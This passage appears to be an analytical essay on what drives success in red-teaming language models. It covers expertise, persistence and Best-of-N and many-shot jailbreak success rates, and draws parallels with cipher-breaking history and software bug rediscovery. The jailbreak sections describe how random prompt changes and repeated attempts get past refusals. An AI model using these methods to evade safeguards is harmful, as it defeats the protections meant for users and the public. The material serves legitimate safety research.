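An expert may find a new attack first because they know more about the potentially harmful subject or have made more attempts, not because they are better at attacking models. Either advantage could be mistaken for general skill or for knowledge of many specific attacks.

### Recognising a dangerous answer

Suppose a red-teamer wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone grow a dangerous microbe. The chatbot refuses the direct question but answers a dozen others about routine lab work. A skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology might see only textbook advice and report nothing, while a biologist might notice that one answer solves a problem that usually stops amateurs.

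*Eliciting* an answer means getting the model to give it, while *judging* means deciding whether it is dangerous. A red-teamer's reported success rate depends on both. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected rate like this:

*reported rate = share of dangerous answers recognised × true rate + share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)*

In an invented example, a jailbreaker and a biologist each make 100 attempts. The jailbreaker elicits 20 dangerous answers, recognises 10 of them, and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The biologist elicits only 10 dangerous answers but recognises 9, and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

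| Who attacks and who judges | Dangerous answers elicited | Dangerous answers recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaker does both | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Biologist does both | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Jailbreaker attacks, biologist judges | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The jailbreaker reports 26 successes and the biologist 11, although they find almost the same number of real ones. Together they find 18, provided the biologist reads every answer and not just those the jailbreaker flags.

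Automated judges can disagree even more widely. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two of them to grade the same answers from small open models. One flagged 4.4% of the answers as unsafe and the other 0.3%. In a blind check, humans found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second.

Subject knowledge also helps an attacker decide what to ask for. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of which concerned political activity. They found that complying with one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. An attacker could do well on requests like these without eliciting anything dangerous.

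Feffer and colleagues found that some exercises use a single prompting role, while others separate prompting, judging and reporting. In their own experiments, the attacker was an AI model. Its attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area or one specific harm than when they named something in between, so extra detail about the subject didn't steadily help.

### Red-teamers with first-hand knowledge

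People can also gain subject expertise by experiencing the harm themselves. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. After 20 minutes of training, the participants had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express this stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful (63%), 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

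Participants based their attacks on things that had happened to them or that they feared. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. Another thought that someone who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask such deep questions.

The study can't show whether that is true, because no outsiders attempted the same task. The 63% might reflect the participants' experience, but it might also reflect their training or chatbots that would have misbehaved for anyone. Kim and colleagues had also given them optional templates for several attack families. Most participants kept these open while they worked, struggled at first, and improved after their first success. They then reused what had worked, changing the details. This looks a lot like people acquiring attack knowledge in under an hour.

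The participants also graded their own attacks. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes, with a correlation of .49. They may have been better at eliciting biased answers, or quicker to call an answer biased. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control conditions and call for direct comparisons between members of a stereotyped group and outsiders.

In such a comparison, both groups could have the same models, training and time, and each could then judge all the answers without knowing who had elicited them. If insiders elicited more answers that both groups considered harmful, their experience would have helped them attack. Their experience would have affected their judging if they only flagged more answers as harmful.

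Kim and colleagues describe earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. In healthcare research they describe, medical professionals identified critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. These findings suggest that subject expertise changes which failures people notice, but they are not evidence that it helps people get past a refusal.

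### How far persistence can go

Repeated attempts can make up for a lack of both skill and knowledge. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Consider a novice whose attempts succeed 0.5% of the time and an expert whose attempts succeed 8.5% of the time:

- The novice makes 500 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.
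- The expert makes 30 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.915³⁰, or about 7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 93%.

The expert is 17 times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but the two would look equal in a record that shows only who broke the model. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of successes, which is about 2.5 for both.

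Automated attempts are cheap. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used a program that repeatedly made random changes to a harmful request and resent it until the target complied. The program had no strategy and did not adjust its changes after refusals. With up to 100 attempts per request, it got GPT-4o to comply with half of a set of 159 requests, at a cost of $9.

Repeating a request unchanged can work about as well as more elaborate methods. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to Llama 2, a 2023 model, on a setting that made its answers unusually varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used about as many attempts, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and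 these were the same 160 requests, many of which were harmless.

Many attempts also give a judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who never elicits anything dangerous still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success after 100 attempts. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by checking every flagged answer by hand, but they counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete. A subject expert might have asked whether the information would help anyone.

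The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from refusals will do better than the formula predicts. One who keeps sending the same message may do worse, especially if the model is set to answer as predictably as possible. With that setting, Hughes and colleagues gained very little from sending unaltered requests 500 times.

The formula also fails when some requests are harder than others. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the random changes succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts. If every request had been equally hard, *p* would have been about 0.5%, and the success rate would have passed 99% by the 1,000th attempt. The actual rate was only 78% after 10,000 attempts.

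### Why extra attempts bring smaller gains

Hughes and colleagues found that results for many models roughly followed a *power law*, in which one quantity changes in proportion to a fixed power of another. If ASR is the attack success rate and *N* the number of attempts per request, then

*−log(ASR) = a × N*⁻ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. A curve through the two Claude figures has a *b* of about 0.28 and predicts a success rate of 62% after 1,000 attempts. By fitting such curves to the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the final rates, after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

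The power law is puzzling at first, because the chance that a single request still hasn't succeeded should shrink much faster, exponentially, with repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains it by the wide spread in difficulty between requests. An invented example with three requests shows how this works.

| Attempts per request | Easy request (10% per attempt) | Medium request (0.1%) | Hard request (0.001%) | Average of the three | If all three had the average chance (3.4%) |
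|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% | 29% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 100% |

The easy request succeeds almost at once and then adds nothing to the average. Further gains come from the harder requests, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds only 15 to 18 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large numbers of attempts, the average follows a power law if the density of requests with a per-attempt success chance of *p* is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹ as *p* approaches zero. Under mild conditions, only this pattern produces a power law. When *b* is small, many requests have a success chance close to zero, so the average rises slowly.

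This also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception. The success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no large group of extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the spread matters by making Llama 2's answers more random. Across most settings, the average chance of success on a single attempt stayed at about 20%. But with more randomness, many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, which raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

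More recent studies have used the spread to make better predictions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, because the formula assumes that a request that failed all 100 times will never succeed. If the true chance of success were 0.5% per attempt, the request would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

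Biroli disputes the fixed power law. In tests on small open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred, so repeated attempts eventually succeeded faster than a fixed law would predict. Biroli's alternative assumes fewer extremely hard requests than the power law does. When fitted to at most 100 attempts, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another. Nobody has yet shown which account better describes today's leading models.

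All these forecasts concern more attempts of the same kind. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) likewise predicts how risk grows as the public sends a model more queries, but does not consider changes in the type of query. A skilled attacker may make the most difference by trying a different kind of attack.

### How these explanations can pass for skill or knowledge

An attacker's apparent skill can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 mini in two ways, with a model trained to generate attacks and by making random changes to the text. The trained attacker did better on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

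Attackers who are given easy requests can appear to have a skill that carries over to new models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts they took and found that the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Someone who happened to work on the easier requests would therefore tend to do well on one model after another, so a fair comparison also has to give attackers the same requests.

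Luck can also look like attack knowledge. A program that makes thousands of random attempts ends up with a collection of prompts that worked, and anyone who sees only the collection might assume that its owner knows what works. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent their successful text prompts, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time. The researchers also couldn't find any meaningful pattern linking the random changes to the content of the requests. Still, re-sending those prompts was far more effective than starting again with new random attempts, so the collection did contain some useful knowledge about those particular requests.

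Knowing a specific attack can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Many-shot jailbreaking, a known attack, succeeded on 6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. Combined with random changes to the prompt, it succeeded on 74% with 274 attempts per request, while random changes alone took about 6,000 attempts to reach the same rate.

Subject expertise is easiest to mistake for general skill when every test is in the expert's own field. A biologist who finds dangerous answers in one new model after another may seem to be good at red-teaming in general, but may do poorly when testing for financial fraud. The biologist's successful questions can also look like attack knowledge once a colleague writes them down. A jailbreaker without training in biology could reuse them, but might not recognise which answers were dangerous or know what to ask next.

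Persistence is a weaker explanation for success against well-defended targets. The public bug bounty on Claude Fable 5 produced one jailbreak for about every 50,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about 35,000 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding. UK AISI's expert needed roughly seven hours to break a different well-defended model, and a person typing for that long could make only a small fraction of those attempts.

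## What the history of code-breaking shows

Red-teamers have attacked chatbots for only a few years, but people have been breaking ciphers for more than a thousand. That history is long enough to show what happens to a clever attack after someone invents it, and whether people hired for their talent did better than people who knew the existing methods.

### How an insight became arithmetic

A *cipher* uses a secret key to make a message unreadable to outsiders, and *cryptanalysis* means reading the message without being given the key. The simplest ciphers always replace a given letter with the same symbol. In the ninth century, the Arab scholar Al-Kindi explained how to break them by counting how often each symbol appears. E makes up about 13% of the letters in ordinary English, so the most common symbol in a long English message probably stands for E.

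The Vigenère cipher defeats simple letter counting by changing the substitution from one letter of the message to the next. With the key CAB, the first letter moves two places along the alphabet, the second stays where it is, the third moves one place, and the pattern repeats. An E can become G, E or F, depending on its position in the message.

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early computing machines, may have found a way to break this cipher as early as 1846, but he didn't publish it. Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian officer, published the method in 1863. It works because a common word will sometimes fall on the same part of the key twice. With the key CAB, "the" becomes VHF whenever it starts on the C. If one string of letters recurs after 30 places and another after 48, the length of the key probably divides both numbers, which suggests a key of six letters, or perhaps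 three or two. With a six-letter key, the codebreaker puts every sixth letter in the same column. All the letters in a column have moved by the same amount, so Al-Kindi's counting works again.

Five years after Kasiski's book, Lewis Carroll described a version of the cipher and called it unbreakable. Carroll taught mathematics at Oxford and could surely have followed Kasiski's argument, but he apparently hadn't come across it.

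Around 1920 the American cryptanalyst William Friedman replaced the hunt for repeated strings with a formula. His *index of coincidence* is the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. If a letter occurs *n* times in a text of *N* letters, then

*index = sum of n(n − 1) over all letters ÷ N(N − 1)*

BANANA has three As, two Ns and one B, so its index of coincidence is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (6 × 5), or about 0.27. Six letters are too few to give a typical value. A long English text has an index of about 0.067, and random letters have one of about 0.038, or 1 in 26. Swapping every letter for a fixed substitute doesn't change the index, because the number of matching pairs stays the same.

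To find the length of a Vigenère key, a codebreaker can try different numbers of columns and calculate the index within each. The table shows the values to expect from a long English message with a six-letter key, assuming letters with different shifts match no more often than random ones.

| Columns tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected index | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.067 |

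A clerk who has never heard of Babbage can do these sums and see that six columns stand out. The attack-knowledge view predicts this, since a written method lets a novice repeat what once took an exceptional mind. But Friedman's index depends on the uneven use of letters in ordinary language, not on the Vigenère cipher, so it also helps with unfamiliar ciphers. Knowledge that transfers in this way is part of general skill, even though anyone can learn it from a book.

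### Enigma as a test of recruitment

In July 1928 the German army began broadcasting messages enciphered on Enigma machines. An Enigma machine sent each letter through a plugboard and a set of turning wheels, or rotors, so the substitution changed with every keystroke. Poland's Cipher Bureau tried to read the messages and failed. In January 1929 it helped start a cryptology course for mathematics students at Poznań University. Germany had ruled the region until after the First World War, and many students there spoke German. The bureau later hired three of the course's students: Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski.

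At the end of 1932 Rejewski worked out the wiring of the military Enigma without having seen one. He began with a weakness in how the Germans used it. Operators chose three letters as the key for each message and enciphered them twice at the start, so the first and fourth letters of the ciphertext stood for the same letter. If one day's messages show that D in first place always goes with V in fourth place, V with P, and P with D, those three letters form a closed loop. Rejewski used the theory of permutations, the mathematics of rearrangements, to show that the plugboard affects which letters are in each loop but not the loops' lengths, so he could study the rotors separately from the plugboard.

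Rejewski also had help from a spy, Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked at the German armed forces' cipher office. Schmidt had sold Enigma instructions and lists of daily settings to French intelligence, which passed copies to Poland. The settings removed many of the unknowns from Rejewski's equations. He still had to guess how the wires ran from the keyboard to the rotors, and he guessed correctly that they ran in alphabetical order.

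Poland had changed both its recruits and its information, so we can't tell from its success alone which mattered more. As a rough comparison, French and British codebreakers saw the first of Schmidt's documents in 1931 and made no headway. Rejewski also had some later documents, and Poland had more reason to persist, but the comparison suggests that the documents weren't enough without a mathematician. Rejewski himself thought the documents had been decisive. In his case, talent and knowledge of the target seem to have multiplied each other's effects rather than simply adding to them.

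Britain took longer to hire mathematicians. Its codebreaking service had relied mainly on linguists and classicists, and recruited its first mathematician, Peter Twinn, in 1939. Bletchley Park, its wartime centre, then brought together mathematicians such as Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, the classicist Dilly Knox, and strong chess players such as Hugh Alexander. Codebreakers with subject expertise in German and military habits could guess phrases that a message probably contained, and the mathematicians designed machines to test those guesses.

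Recruitment to Bletchley Park was less whimsical than popular accounts suggest. The authorities approached some entrants in a timed crossword contest that *The Daily Telegraph* held in January 1942. By then Bletchley had been reading Enigma messages for two years and had found most of its leading codebreakers through universities and personal contacts. Turing did not break Enigma alone. By early 1945 Bletchley and its outstations employed about 9,000 people, most of them women, and much of the work consisted of running machines, keeping indexes and handling messages. Rejewski said that he and his colleagues named the *bomba*, a Polish codebreaking machine, for lack of a better idea, although another story says Różycki named it after an ice-cream dessert.

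### What happened when Germany changed the system

The Poles built up a large stock of knowledge about Enigma. Its three rotors could be in any of six orders and 17,576 starting positions, which gives 105,456 combinations. Rejewski's team spent more than a year making a card catalogue of the loop lengths for every combination. With the finished catalogue, they could often find the day's rotor settings in under 20 minutes.

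Then the Germans began to change the machine and the way they used it, much as a developer changes a model's safeguards.

| German change | Effect on the codebreakers | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| New wiring in one component, November 1937 | The card catalogue became useless | The Poles compiled a new one |
| New way of sending message keys, September 1938 | The new catalogue became useless too | They built the *bomba* and designed perforated sheets that revealed possible settings |
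| Two extra rotors to choose from, December 1938 | The number of rotor orders rose from 6 to 60 | They worked out the new wiring but lacked the equipment to keep up |
| Operators stopped enciphering message keys twice, May 1940 | The perforated sheets stopped working on most messages | Bletchley relied on guessed phrases and Turing's machines |

A catalogue of known settings became useless overnight, but the same three mathematicians found other ways to break the cipher. Their success after this fix fits general skill better than accumulated knowledge of specific attacks. However, they already knew how the rotors worked, and they worked out the wiring of the two new ones because one German network was still using the old procedure.

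British codebreakers had failed for years to break the military Enigma machine on their own. In July 1939 the Poles gave Britain and France their methods and copies of the machine, and by the following January the codebreakers at Bletchley were reading wartime Enigma messages. They were talented, but they had needed Polish knowledge to get started.

Much of what Bletchley's codebreakers learned afterwards was about the people using the machines. German forces sometimes sent the same message in two ciphers, one of which the codebreakers could already read, such as a weather cipher. The codebreakers called these pairs "kisses" and used the readable version to attack the other. The Enigma with a plugboard would have been unbreakable at the time if German forces had adopted good operating procedures and enforced them properly.

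### An attack that stayed secret for sixteen years

In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 to protect sensitive but unclassified data. DES scrambles 64 bits (zeros and ones) at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. Its main defence is a set of small substitution tables called S-boxes. IBM consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, and didn't fully explain how it had chosen the tables. Some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a secret weakness in them.

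Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes from round to round. The difference is useful because mixing in the key doesn't affect it. For example, 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third bit. Mixing in the key 0110 flips the second and third bits of each, which gives 1101 and 1111. These still differ only in the third bit, as they would with any other key.

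The S-boxes do change the difference, but some input differences lead to particular output differences more often than they would by chance. The attacker finds a likely sequence of differences through most of the rounds, then tries possible values for part of the last round's key. With enough pairs, the correct value produces the predicted difference noticeably more often than the wrong ones.

Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted differential cryptanalysis surprisingly well, and that small changes to its design would have made it much weaker. Their attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. The same method needed only eight to break the original four-round version of FEAL, a cipher that Japanese designers had published in 1987.

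Don Coppersmith, who had helped IBM design DES, explained in 1994 that IBM had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. The NSA knew of it too. After talking to the agency, IBM kept its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

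An NSA analyst who broke a series of new civilian ciphers in 1980 would have done so partly by using a method that outsiders had never seen, but to them the analyst might have looked like a genius.

Biham and Shamir are better evidence of skill, since they couldn't have read about an attack that others were keeping secret. They did have earlier published work on ciphers to draw on. And although two groups found the same attack, this may only mean that it was the natural next idea for anyone who studied ciphers of this kind closely enough. (Rediscovery in software gives a larger sample.)

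### The attack IBM did not prepare for

The cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a method called linear cryptanalysis in 1993. The attacker looks for a simple relation between certain bits of the message, the ciphertext and the key. The relation must hold slightly more or less than half the time, so that each message and its ciphertext give a weak clue about the key.

Many weak clues can add up to a strong one. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks fair after 100 tosses, but after 40,000 it will have produced about 400 more heads than a fair coin would, four times the usual random variation. Linear cryptanalysis applies the same reasoning to millions or trillions of messages. The attacker must know what the messages say but doesn't have to choose them, so this attack is usually easier to arrange than a differential attack.

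IBM had not specially strengthened DES against Matsui's attack, which needed about 9 trillion known messages, roughly a sixteenth of the number that differential cryptanalysis needed. In 1994 Matsui reported the first public experimental attack on the full cipher, which took 12 workstations 50 days.

DES is therefore a good test of how much its designers' skill could achieve without specific knowledge. They found differential cryptanalysis and defended against it years before it became public, but that defence did not protect DES as well against a related attack. The closest thing to a general defence was the number of rounds, since more rounds make both attacks harder.

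Matsui had taken inspiration from Biham and Shamir's work while researching error-correcting codes. In 1994 Susan Langford and Martin Hellman combined the two methods, linear and differential cryptanalysis. Their attack could recover ten bits of the key from a version of DES reduced to eight rounds, using 512 chosen messages, with an 80% success rate. Within a few years of differential cryptanalysis becoming public, other people had extended it in ways its inventors had not published. The people who extended it were skilled, but they also had more ideas to work from than anyone outside IBM and the NSA had in 1980.

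In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made DES unusable in practice without either method. It built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another. This was feasible because a 56-bit key has only about 72 quadrillion possible values.

### Learning to break ciphers

Schneier, who thinks the security mindset is hard to teach, has also written a self-study course in cryptanalysis. He says people learn to break ciphers by breaking ciphers. Reading other people's attacks helps, but students also have to adapt old techniques and invent new ones. The course uses ciphers that experts have already broken, so students can attempt an attack before looking up the answer.

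The Americans took a similar approach in the 1930s. Friedman hired young mathematicians, trained them in the known methods, and gave them real systems to work on. In 1940 a team led by one of them, Frank Rowlett, broke the Japanese diplomatic cipher that the Americans called PURPLE, without having seen the machine that produced it.

Schneier's advice to practise on varied ciphers suggests that codebreakers need more than talent or a memorised list of attacks. Varied practice teaches them to recognise familiar patterns and gives them a better chance of applying a principle to a new case. Red-teamers could train the same way on older models with known weaknesses, provided their final test is on a model whose weaknesses they have not studied.

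### What AI codebreakers did in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model worked from a blurry scan of a page in a 1969 journal and took six hours. Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, jobs that different specialists normally do.

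Church is a clear case of a novice doing what had been experts' work, but the model may have supplied any of the four things that explain success. It had presumably read about frequency counts, Kasiski's method and much else, and it could read French and recognise military language. Church gives most of the credit to persistence. He told AFP that historians often leave such ciphers alone because solving them takes so much time and they have more important problems. A cipher may therefore go unsolved for 200 years because few people have tried it.

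Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September. He expects some to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data for them. The obstacle would then be a lack of knowledge or too little ciphertext, and no amount of skill can solve a message that is too short to have a unique solution.

Some of the claimed solutions need checking. LaLIST's *Des centaines de textes historiques « déchiffrés » par l'IA* (2026), a notice from a French research information service, describes hundreds of internet users deciphering texts from the fifteenth to the twentieth century and raises the question of what to make of the results. Church asked Tomokiyo to verify his solution. A long text is easier to check because a wrong key is very unlikely to turn two dozen lines of symbols into sensible French.

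Another success concerned a puzzle about a set of standard elliptic curves that the US government published in 2000. Computers use these mathematical objects to sign messages and agree on keys. The NSA had supplied the "seeds", the numbers from which others could derive the curves, without saying where the seeds came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known explanation, that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made them from a joke phrase similar to "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, a post on Schneier's blog, presents the search for the phrase as a password-cracking challenge with a $12,000 prize.

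The NSA had used an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock, rather than a phrase. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced the prize, reproduced the answer from Anthropic's team and explained it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for the most widely used curve, P-256, was the 1,842nd that the program tried after starting from a time on 16 August 1997. The years 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds, so a computer can easily search them once somebody thinks of the clock.

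Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke phrase. Claude solved it in under half an hour. The human searchers knew more about the history, but what they knew was wrong. Their inherited knowledge got in the way, and a fresh look at the problem helped. Still, Claude could have picked up the phrase theory in training, and it certainly needed knowledge of random number generators and clocks from the 1990s. It is also hard to say how much people contributed, because Valsorda credits ten Anthropic employees and doesn't mention Claude.

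None of these results clearly favours general skill or attack knowledge, because the models had read so much of the published literature. A model that applies Kasiski's method to an unsolved letter may be reasoning well, remembering well, or both. Researchers could learn more by training a model only on text from before 1846 and asking it to break a Vigenère cipher, or by giving today's models a new kind of cipher that resists every published method.

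### A possible repeat of the DES story

At the start of December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the advice followed private warnings from leading AI companies. The NSA's statement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), refers to "recent discoveries" that affect some systems in current use. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said it posed "no immediate threat".

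Specialists disagree about what the discovery is. Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Six weeks earlier, he was recommending the government's standard curves. Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the NSA's previous guidance already included the larger curve and the other older method that the advisory still allows.

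Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known about a weakness for more than a decade and that AI models have now found it independently. One of his clues is that the NSA's 2015 list of approved methods did not include P-256. This is speculation, and the NSA's preference for larger curves has more innocent explanations. If Wang is right, AI models have, like Biham and Shamir, found an attack they could not have read about. That would be stronger evidence of general skill than the Napoleonic letters. Until someone publishes the attack, outsiders can't tell how much of it came from known methods or from people.

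### Why AI models are different targets

DES is the same cipher today as it was in 1977. Anyone can read its specification, and an attack that worked on it in 1994 still works. Governments eventually replaced DES, but nobody could patch it without creating a different cipher. The developer of an AI model can retrain it or add a classifier within weeks, and may not tell attackers what has changed. Knowledge of a particular attack therefore stays useful much longer in cryptanalysis than in red-teaming, and a stock of old attacks probably helps a red-teamer less than the history of ciphers suggests. Enigma is a closer parallel than DES, because its users kept changing the machine and their procedures.

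Success is also clearer with a cipher than with a jailbreak, because the correct key turns every message into readable text every time. Hughes and colleagues found that a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Even when one works, experts may disagree about whether the answer is dangerous, since no specification lists every dangerous answer.

Cryptographers can also calculate a good deal about a cipher's resistance to a known attack before anyone tries it. IBM's designers could work out how often each difference would pass through an S-box and choose the tables accordingly. Nobody can yet calculate how well a language model will resist role-play or false authority, so developers have to test it by having people or programs attack it.

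## Who finds the same software flaws, and when searching stops paying

Software developers can't calculate how many security flaws a large program contains either, so they pay people to look for them. Records of these searches show how often two people find the same flaw and how quickly searchers stop finding new ones.

In a *penetration test*, a company hires a few professionals to break into its systems, usually over one or two weeks, and pays for their time. In a bug bounty, the company pays for the flaws people find, usually only if it didn't already know about them. Bounty hunters therefore have a reason to avoid looking in obvious places, while penetration testers are expected to report obvious flaws too.

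### How often two people report the same flaw

*Rediscovery* happens when a second party independently finds the same flaw. The first version of *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covered more than 4,300 flaws and reported that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year.

That figure was too high because it included reports that Chrome's bug database labelled as duplicates even though both came from Google's automated testing system or from the same person. In October 2017 Herr and colleagues published a revision that counts a duplicate only when two different parties reported the flaw. It covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and puts the overall rate at 12.7%.

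| Software | Flaws | With a second discoverer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

Second discoveries tend to come soon after the first. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws were found again within a month of the first report, and only 10.2% within a year. This is partly an effect of counting reports, since people have little reason to report a flaw once the developer has published a fix. A flaw that many people would eventually have found may have only one recorded discoverer if the developer fixed it within days.

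Poor records also hide some rediscoveries. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. OpenSSL's list credits only the Google researcher.

Less serious flaws seem more likely to be found more than once. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of the flaws in its most serious category had a second discoverer, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. This would be expected if serious flaws are harder to find, although the rewards also affect where people look.

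### Why secret flaws have a lower rate

Governments and criminals sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that they can use it. Such a flaw is called a *zero-day* while the software's developer doesn't know about it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of zero-days. CyberScoop reports that other people had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

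Chrome's rate after one month was already about eight times RAND's rate after three months, so the difference in time periods doesn't explain the gap. The two studies counted different events. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) quotes RAND's definition, which covers flaws "publicly discovered and disclosed by another entity". If a second intelligence agency had found one of the flaws and also kept it secret, RAND would not have counted it. Herr and colleagues counted any second report that reached the developer before the fix, and bounties encourage such reports.

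The flaws were probably different too. Stockpilers want flaws that others will not find soon, and they lose the easy ones as other people report them. A bug database contains all reported flaws, including ones that several hunters noticed in the same week.

Judging by RAND's figures, some flaws may have been much harder to find than others. If each flaw had the same 5.7% chance of rediscovery every year, other people would have found about 56% of them after 14 years, not 40%.

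Neither rate directly measures how similar two attackers are. A secret stockpile could have a low rate even if attackers know all the same techniques, as long as the remaining flaws are hard to find. A high rate on Android could mean that hunters share techniques, or that Android had many easy flaws during the 17 months the data cover.

### What outside hunters and internal teams find

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) had much more data, with 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. They separated flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from flaws in development releases, which mostly testers use.

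| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hunters who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |
| Flaws with a second discoverer | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |

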